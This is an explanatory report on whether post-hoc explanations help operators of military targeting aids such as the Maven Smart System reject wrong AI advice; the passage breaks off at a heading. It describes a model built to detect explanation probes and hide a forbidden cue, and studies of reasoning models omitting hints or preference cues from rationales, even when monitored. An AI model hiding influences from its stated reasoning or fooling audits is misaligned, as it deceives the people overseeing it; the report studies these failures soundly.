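# Post-hoc explanations and operator trust in military decision-support AI

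## What is calibrated trust in a military decision aid?

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. It may label a vehicle in drone video as a tank, rank a list of possible targets, or propose which aircraft should attack. The operator acts on this output or passes it on, and a commander authorises the action. The software is often right but sometimes wrong, and a wrong recommendation can look just like a right one.

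Developers and researchers often propose post-hoc explanations to help operators trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers call this match between a person's trust and the system's performance calibrated trust. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by the model itself or a separate method, such as a heat map laid over the image, a list of feature weights or a written rationale. Common ways of measuring calibrated trust can give opposite results for the same behaviour, so the term needs a careful definition.

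Several armies already use such systems in combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mentions Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data. The American Maven Smart System is better documented publicly than most.

### One recommendation in the Maven Smart System

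The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The project's main software platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. At a conference in September 2026, a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official said there that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. A month later, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

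Suppose a drone films a missile launcher on the back of a truck. Computer-vision models search the video, and if they find a match, a yellow box appears around the truck on an analyst's screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what happens next. The same map-based display brings in satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The analyst reviews the label and confirms or discards it. Later, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the truck, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

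Staff do a good deal of work between the label and the choice of weapon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Soldiers practised finding and identifying possible targets, filtering out unlawful ones, prioritising the rest and assigning them to firing units. The software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. With it, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000.

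"Recommendation" therefore covers several outputs. The label may be wrong even when the choice of aircraft is excellent. A commander at the end of this chain sees a label that an analyst has already accepted, so a mistake the analyst missed looks like a checked fact.

Large language models have since made the process faster. They help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action, according to CSIS. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, says the system now processes 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000, and warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding, GZERO Media (2026) reported. Palantir's representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that parts of the platform can go further, running automatically to the point where a human approves a target and the software makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon,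 Rozouvan wrote in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In that arrangement, the approval is most of what the human contributes, so its quality matters a great deal.

### Trust, reliance and good reliance

Trust is an operator's belief that the system will perform well, while reliance is the operator's behaviour in accepting or rejecting its advice. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) uses the notion of calibration from a much-cited 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, who treat it as the accuracy of the trust judgment. A person can believe a system is trustworthy when it is not, so calibration can only be judged by comparing that belief with the system's real performance.

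Maven's users have at different times relied on it very little and very heavily. Special operators in Somalia received the first algorithms in 2017, found them useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. One problem was that the software analyzed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Years later, an officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." in a rapid staccato to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions.

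We can't tell whether the operators in Somalia were prejudiced against machines, or whether the officer had blind faith in them, without knowing which pieces of advice were right. Kraus notes that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong even after the operators had found some use for them, so switching the software off may have been quite sensible. The officer may have been looking at a long run of correct detections.

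Researchers usually call good reliance "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and adopts a definition in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This requires more than an accurate general opinion of the system. An operator may know that an aid is right 80 times in 100 but still be unable to tell whether the next recommendation is one of the 20 that are wrong. An operator who responds by accepting every recommendation will accept all 20.

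### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. That leaves four possibilities.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | False acceptance (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate (H) is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the false-acceptance rate (F) is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, so F = 1 − correct rejection rate.

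Psychologists often combine H and F with the help of signal detection theory, a method for studying how observers pick out a signal from noise. It yields a measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), and a measure of response bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the model behind the formulas, each recommendation strikes the operator as more or less convincing. Right recommendations are more convincing on average than wrong ones, and both kinds scatter around their averages in bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At zero, the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. The operator accepts any recommendation that is convincing enough to pass a threshold, and c is the position of that threshold.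 The operator accepts recommendations readily when c is negative and reluctantly when it is positive.

An explanation could therefore make it easier to tell right advice from wrong, which raises d′. Or it could make all advice more persuasive, right or wrong, which lowers c and leaves the operator no better at spotting errors.

The two familiar terms for misplaced reliance fit imperfectly into the same table. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to wait for it, when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect guidance, which is a false acceptance. For example, in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario by critics of military AI, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a man's risk score, skips part of it and confirms the score. In an error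 of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. If Maven's models miss the launcher and no yellow box appears, an analyst who has stopped looking at the unmarked parts of the picture will miss it too. The four-outcome table and the experiments that follow its design leave out such errors because there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. It can lead to misses, but a single miss does not prove aversion, just as a single false acceptance does not prove bias. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, people identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a visual guide. In some harder rounds a distinguishing feature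 was hidden, so following wrong advice might have been a reasonable gamble. The researchers also concede that a person who keeps their first answer may distrust the algorithm or may just be confident in that answer.

### When accuracy rises and more wrong advice gets through

These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One group of operators sees only the recommendations, while a comparable group sees the same recommendations with explanations.

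| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Hit rate | 87.5% | 100% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 86 |
| Wrong recommendations acted on | 8 | 14 |

Operators who saw explanations accepted 94 recommendations, compared with 78 in the other group, and caught half as many of the system's mistakes. About 15 per cent of the recommendations they acted on were wrong, compared with about 10 per cent in the other group. A developer could still truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy from 82 to 86 per cent. Because these operators accepted more recommendations, they would probably also have scored higher on a trust questionnaire.

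The gain in accuracy arises because 80 of the 100 recommendations are right. A person who accepts more of them therefore tends to score better, and one who accepted all of them without looking would still score 80. Raees and Papangelis object to accuracy as a measure for the same reason, since people who merely comply with a good enough system perform well.

Accuracy also depends on conditions that can change suddenly. If both groups keep the same habits but only 50 of the 100 recommendations are right, the group without explanations makes about 74 correct decisions and the group with explanations 65. The group without explanations does better whenever fewer than about 71 recommendations in 100 are right. Military systems do face such changes. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed, and Manson says in Bateman and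 Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that Maven's models were at first unsuited to Ukrainian snow and to tanks. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A success rate in detection is not quite the share of recommendations that are right, but after a fall of that size, a habit of readily accepting recommendations would no longer be justified.

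Signal detection theory gives no clear answer on whether the explanations in the example helped operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations, d′ is 1.40. With explanations, the hit rate is 100 per cent, which makes z(1), and therefore d′, infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each number of acceptances and 1 to each total. After it, d′ rises from 1.37 to 2.0 with explanations, which suggests that they improved discrimination. But the hit rate minus the false-acceptance rate falls from 0.475 to 0.30, which suggests that they made it worse. The measures disagree because d′ gives great weight to a perfect record, and all six recommendations that the operators with explanations rejected were wrong. This is weak evidence of better discrimination, because if those operators had also rejected just two of the 80 right recommendations,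 d′ would be 1.37 in both groups. The change in c, from −0.44 to −1.50, is much less fragile and shows that operators with explanations were far readier to accept recommendations.

So neither summary number can replace the two rates, and when one rate improves while the other worsens, the overall judgment depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Without explanations, the operators missed 10 right recommendations and acted on 8 wrong ones. With explanations, they missed none and acted on 14 wrong ones. The explanations prevented 10 misses but added 6 false acceptances, so they did more harm than good if a false acceptance is more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as harmful as a miss.

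In much civilian work, accepting a wrong recommendation may do about as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In the use of force, it can do far more, because acting on a wrong recommendation may kill civilians or friendly troops, while a crew that passes over a real launcher can sometimes find it again an hour later. But an air-defence operator who rejects a correct warning of an incoming missile may lose a ship. The balance varies by mission, which is a reason to report both kinds of error and let the people who know the mission weigh them.

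### Why trust questionnaires cannot settle the matter

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. After using a system, people rate how much they agree with statements about its reliability or usefulness, and the researcher averages the answers. A higher score is desirable only if the system deserves the trust. A more serious problem is that a questionnaire records a general impression, whereas good reliance consists of separate judgments about separate recommendations. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and that people who distrust a system may have to rely on it anyway. The second situation is probably familiar in military headquarters, where operators seldom choose the software.

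The aircraft experiment shows that two groups with nearly the same trust score can differ by a factor of two in how often they switch to wrong AI advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, but the cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In a statistical model of the results, people's beliefs about AI did not help to predict who would follow the wrong advice either. The groups differed in other respects, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, so the comparison cannot explain why the cadets did better.

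Questionnaires are still useful to developers, because low trust may be a sign that people will switch a system off, as the operators in Somalia did. But questionnaires cannot show whether switching it off would be a mistake.

Counting behaviour is better, but the choice of what to count matters. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI, but neither figure separates good reliance from bad. Even the four outcomes don't always show whether someone relied on the AI, because an analyst who has already recognised a launcher and then sees the label "launcher" agrees with the software without relying on it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, see the advice, and then decide again. Researchers can then calculate two further shares. Relative AI reliance is how often people who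 began with a wrong answer switched to right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with a right answer kept it when the advice was wrong.

The two-step design makes the experiments less realistic. On a Maven screen, the yellow box is part of the picture, so the analyst may never form an opinion without it. Most of the experiments also let participants only accept or reject the advice, while an analyst with time to spare can ask for another drone pass. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or online workers, who faced few consequences for their mistakes.

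An explanation calibrates trust if it helps people tell right advice from wrong. The clearest evidence would be that people given explanations reject more of the wrong recommendations than people without them, and still accept as many of the right ones. Accepting more of the right ones and no more of the wrong ones would also count. If people accept more of both, the explanation may only have made the advice more persuasive.

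An experiment also needs enough wrong recommendations to detect the difference, and a system that performs well produces few. In the invented example, the fall from 12 correct rejections to 6 is the most worrying result in the table. But each group had only 20 cases, and if each case were a separate person's decision, the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a standard test.

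## What do post-hoc explanations reveal about a model?

An explanation can help an operator tell right advice from wrong only if it contains information that bears on whether the advice is right. Most explanation methods aim only to describe how the model arrived at its output. That description may be accurate or inaccurate whether the output is right or wrong.

When a model labels an object as a suspected missile launcher, three questions are easily confused: whether the explanation describes what produced the label, whether the object is a launcher, and whether the operator can tell from the explanation if it is. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what produced the output. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation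 seems to people. Sun warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may give users unjustified confidence.

### What each method would show an operator

Suppose a model gives the truck in the drone video a score of 0.9 for "missile launcher", on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software draws a yellow box around anything that scores above 0.5.

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the picture. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels and produces a coarser map. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of ultrasound scans, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out that such maps show which part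 of an image affected the score but not which feature of that part did. If the operator sees warm colours over the long tube on the truck bed, the score could depend on the tube, the camouflage paint on it, or the shadow along its edge.

LIME, which dates from 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and records the model's score for each copy. Then it fits a simple linear formula to those scores by choosing the weights w that minimise

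Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d)]²

Here zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, f(z) is the model's score for the altered copy, and π(z) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. Researchers call the formula a local surrogate because it approximates the model only for pictures similar to this one. The operator would get a short list of patches and their weights, perhaps with the tube at the top. In LIME's best-known success, its inventors showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

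SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players here are the features of the input, and the payout is the score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for feature j out of d features:

Φⱼ = Σ [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J)]

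The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of features in J. v(J) is the model's average score when the features in J keep their real values and the rest take values from other examples. So the right-hand bracket is the change in average score when feature j is added to J, and the fraction makes every order of adding the features count equally.

Take a model with only two features, the object's shape and its heat. It scores 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with shape alone, 0.3 with heat alone and 0.9 with both. With two features, both fractions in the formula are ½:

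Shape: ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

Heat: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35

The two values add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The operator would see two bars, a longer one for shape and a shorter one for heat.

This calculation uses only the model's scores, so the result doesn't depend on whether the object is actually a launcher. If the object were a school bus with a long outline and a hot engine, and the model gave it the same four scores, shape would still get 0.45 and heat 0.35.

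The two bars also don't show how much of the score depends on shape and heat appearing together. A second model might score 0.55 with shape alone, 0.45 with heat alone and, like the first, 0.1 with neither and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values would be the same. But if the engine cooled, the first model's score would drop to 0.4 and the yellow box would vanish, while the second model's would drop only to 0.55 and the box would stay. Much of the first model's score comes from the combination of shape and heat, and the Shapley formula splits that joint effect evenly between them.

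A counterfactual explanation answers this sort of question directly by giving the smallest change to the input that would change the label. For the first model, the operator might read that the same truck with a cold engine would get no box, which matters because any truck that has just been driven has a hot engine. One case can have several counterfactuals (here, removing the shape would also remove the box), and Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods don't always find the smallest change. For pictures, a generative model also has to draw the altered scene, and Nicolson and colleagues see little guarantee that the result will be plausible.

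Other methods show the operator the new truck next to earlier pictures that the model treats as similar, or next to the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. Nicolson and colleagues used a model that compares parts of a scan with parts of scans from its training, much as a clinician might say that a foetus looks like a 30-week foetus seen before. An analyst could naturally compare a row of old launchers with the picture on the screen. If all the launchers stood in the same desert, the analyst might also wonder whether the model was relying on the background.

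Finally, a language model can write a rationale, for instance that the vehicle has a raised launch tube and that a report placed a missile unit nearby. The model may write it after giving its answer or write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. An operator would read a chain of thought for the same purpose, although it is not strictly post-hoc.

### Maps that survive a scrambled model

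Explanations are hard to test for faithfulness because nobody has the correct explanation of a large network to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) got around this by destroying what the model had learned and checking whether its saliency maps changed.

Researchers took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, and from a hybrid of it with GradCAM did not. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and later maps fell to about zero almost at once when the comparison included the sign of each pixel's value, but the shape of the bird in a test picture remained visible. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled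 labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

The researchers also noticed that several of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. This makes it hard to judge a map by eye, because a neat outline of a truck will look sensible to an analyst whether the network has learned to recognise launchers or has learned nothing.

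The case against particular methods is weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. When each picture contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. However, passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, so the map may still describe the model badly.

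### One picture, several explanations

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. The two-feature model shows how this can happen even when each method is used correctly. Occlusion, another common method, hides one feature at a time and records how much the score falls. LIME's result depends on how much less weight it gives a copy of the input as more features are hidden. In this table, each hidden feature halves the weight.

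| Method | Shape | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.35 |

All these numbers correctly describe the same model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including these three, all approximate the model near the input and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation's error.

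Here the methods at least agree that shape matters more, but with more features they may not. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods explained patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and another gradient method, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. Of 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had run into such disagreements at work. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, people either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

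An analyst who sees only one heat map would not know that explanation methods disagreed, because the developer had already chosen which method to use.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The wolf and snow example suggests a more modest use for explanations: catching a model that relies on the wrong thing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by adding misleading features to training images. In one case, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

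Heat maps highlighted the tag when a picture contained it, but they were much worse at revealing the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that ignored it, so a warm patch on a suspicious object doesn't prove that the model used the object. Rankings of influential training pictures could also mislead. When a network relies on the tag, the rankings favor tagged training pictures, which mostly belong to the class the network predicted, so the match looks reassuring. An analyst could similarly see a row of real launchers just because they all had the same paint.

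The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. When people had no warning about planted cues, they gave the defective models a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the models. When the researchers warned people about possible cues, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as "stripes", so it worked for people who already knew what to look for.

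*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods when the user does not know the cue, and reaches the more positive conclusion that some of them may be effective. A developer with time to inspect thousands of cases is better placed to use such a method than an operator with one case and a deadline.

Someone may also want to keep the cue hidden. Günther and colleagues cite several papers from 2020 onwards in which researchers deliberately manipulated explanations, and one that shows how hard it is to audit explanations afterwards. LIME and SHAP are obvious targets because they test the model on altered inputs that often look unnatural. A dishonest supplier could build a model that detects such inputs and ignores the forbidden cue on them, but still uses it on real ones. A buyer who relies on the supplier's own explanation software has little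 protection against this.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software might fix some of these failures. Several theorems suggest that others are here to stay, at least for models of any complexity.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that credit each feature with part of the score. Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the credits add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, as 0.45 and 0.35 did. Linear means that if a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's credit depends on its own contribution alone. Now suppose a user wants to learn from the credits how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether more heat would raise the score or lower it.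 Any test that uses only the credits satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that it gives the all-clear when the model does not. Each is taken for the model on which it is lowest. Random guessing does as well as the test. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input, with differences far from the input chosen so that both models get the same credits.

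Suppose, for example, that a model's score depends only on engine temperature, rising to a peak at 80 degrees and then falling. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the score minus the average score. At 90 degrees the score is still well above average, so temperature gets a large positive value, even though a hotter engine would lower the score.

This theorem describes the worst case, and explanations may work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight ordinary datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was rather harsh because it evaluated single pixels, while an analyst cares about whole objects. As an alternative, the researchers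 propose querying the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the score. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose score changes smoothly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. A laboratory can do this before a system is fielded more easily than an operator can during a mission.

In more recent work, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is some differentiable function. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and if there is no limit on how sharply the function can bend, it could do anything nearby. If there is a limit on how steep and how curved the function can be, the same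 gradient becomes informative. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. The proofs concern tabular data, so it is unclear how far they apply to drone video. If they do, a heat map needs to come with evidence that the model behaves smoothly around the case being explained.

According to *The Query Channel* (2026), LIME and the version of SHAP that masks parts of the input may fail to find a simple, valid explanation even when one exists, because the masked copies may not contain enough information to recover it.

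Retraining a model can also change which features an explanation ranks as most important. In a typical set of training pictures, launchers have both a distinctive shape and a hot engine, so a network can rely on either and do equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features go together like this, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If one good model relies mainly on shape and an equally good one mainly on heat, a ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to report the features as tied. Among 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings. Averaging over at least 25 separately trained models reduced the flips to less than 1 per cent, but it meant reporting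 ties.

This last theorem is less of a problem for operators than it may sound, because a ranking that flips between versions of the model can still describe each version correctly. But operators can't read "shape first, heat second" as a fact about launchers.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes all these problems to ordinary training, which rewards a model for its predictions and does nothing to make it explainable. A post-hoc method can still succeed on such a model, but there is no guarantee that it will.

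### Rationales that leave out the reason

Written rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but they may not record what happened inside the model. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently played a part, and a faithful rationale should mention it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The model can go directly from the question to the answer without using the written reasoning, even when that reasoning is good enough to support the answer.

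In an early test, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using the same six types of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions, and again counted only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases and the best in 89.9 per cent. Some newer models therefore do much better, though even the best left out the hint in about one case in ten. Training method predicted a model's score better than model size did.

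The rate of acknowledgement also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which exploit the tendency to agree with an answer someone has suggested, in only 53.9 per cent of cases. This is a concern in a headquarters, where the person asking the question may well be a senior officer with an opinion about the answer.

It also matters which text the operator sees. Reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. An operator who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the working text acknowledged it. All these percentages are uncertain, however, because they depend on how the texts are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276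 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A military assistant is more likely to pick up a bias from a document than from a hint in a quiz question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to this. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models two-sided questions, along with a cue about which side the user preferred. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among the answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

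All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came through a tool or when it came as raw material. The gap between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. When the cue came through a tool, every model was also more likely, among all cases with a cue, to give an answer that matched the preference without any such statement. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. If this carries over to military work, the rationale is least reliable in the arrangement that a headquarters would use, where a model searches messages and reports on its own.

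The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Answers matched the cued preference only 43 to 58 per cent of the time, and each question had just two sides, so some answers may have matched by chance. In those cases, the explanation had no influence from the cue to disclose. Young's design largely avoids this problem, because it counts only answers that changed. Neither study covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

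### When an explanation exposes an error

A faithful explanation is most useful when it shows that the model relied on something the operator knows to be irrelevant. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case from a military coalition. A model classifies an enemy vehicle, and the explanation faithfully shows that it focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several kinds of vehicle with the same patterns, and concludes that the label may be wrong.

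A launcher detector can reasonably rely on shape and heat, so when it mistakes a school bus for a launcher, a faithful explanation gives the operator no cause for suspicion. The operator can catch the error only by using a fact that the model lacked. The scenario also includes a vehicle with a new camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. Tomsett and colleagues concede that an explanation alone could mislead the analyst in that case, and they want the model to also report that the input is unfamiliar.

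Written rationales make it even harder to judge faithfulness from the outside. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, argue that an AI's account of its strategy may be plausible and comforting but bear little resemblance to the computation behind it. They add that people may struggle to distinguish even an accurate account from an invented one. A simple aid that displays its actual calculation avoids this particular problem, but a person could not follow a large neural network's calculation on a screen.

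Still, an unfaithful rationale can be useful. Suppose the language model writes that the truck carries a raised launch tube, but the label actually came from a line in an old intelligence report. The rationale is false as an account of the model, but it contains a claim about the truck, and an analyst who looks at the picture and finds no tube has good reason to reject the label. The bars for shape and heat contain no such claim. Whether an explanation describes the model correctly may therefore matter less to an operator than whether it names something in the world that they can check in the time available. Only experiments on people can show whether they actually make the check.

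## Do explanations help people reject wrong AI advice?

In civilian experiments, people who see an explanation tend to accept more of an AI system's right advice, but they rarely reject more of its wrong advice and sometimes reject less. The main exceptions come from experiments in which people could check the answer itself.

### The first tests

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a guess, saw a model's prediction and then chose between the two. Some also saw a bar chart, based on Shapley values, of how far each fact pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers thought that when the model was unsure, no bar might stand out, which would make people wary.

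People who saw the bars switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether the model's confidence was near certainty or near chance, and so did people who didn't see them. However, only nine people saw the bars, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Zhang and colleagues also revisited a more encouraging experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved people's final decisions when they tried to detect deception with a model's help. The model was right 87 per cent of the time and people on their own only 51 per cent, so anything that made people defer to the model would have raised their scores. Zhang and colleagues looked at the model's right and wrong predictions separately and saw that people given explanations were more likely to accept both.

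*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In their own experiment with the language model GPT-5.1, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The model's advice was right 75 per cent of the time, and half the participants also read its written reasons.

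With the reasons, people accepted 74.6 per cent of the right advice, up from 69.9 per cent without them. They rejected 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice, down from 40.0 per cent, but that difference could well be due to chance. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, rose only from 0.27 to 0.35, which is poor in both cases. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent. The participants averaged between 62 and 67 per cent, depending on what they saw, because when they overrode the model they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

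Half the participants in the experiment also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical specifications, alongside its overall advice. When the two conclusions agreed, people accepted the advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement had little effect. Overall, showing the separate conclusions reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. An operator using a military system that combines several sensors might likewise be more inclined to accept its advice when both the camera and the radar point to a launcher. In the field, agreement between independent sensors can be real evidence, but two models trained on similar data can also make the same mistake.

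### What the pooled studies show

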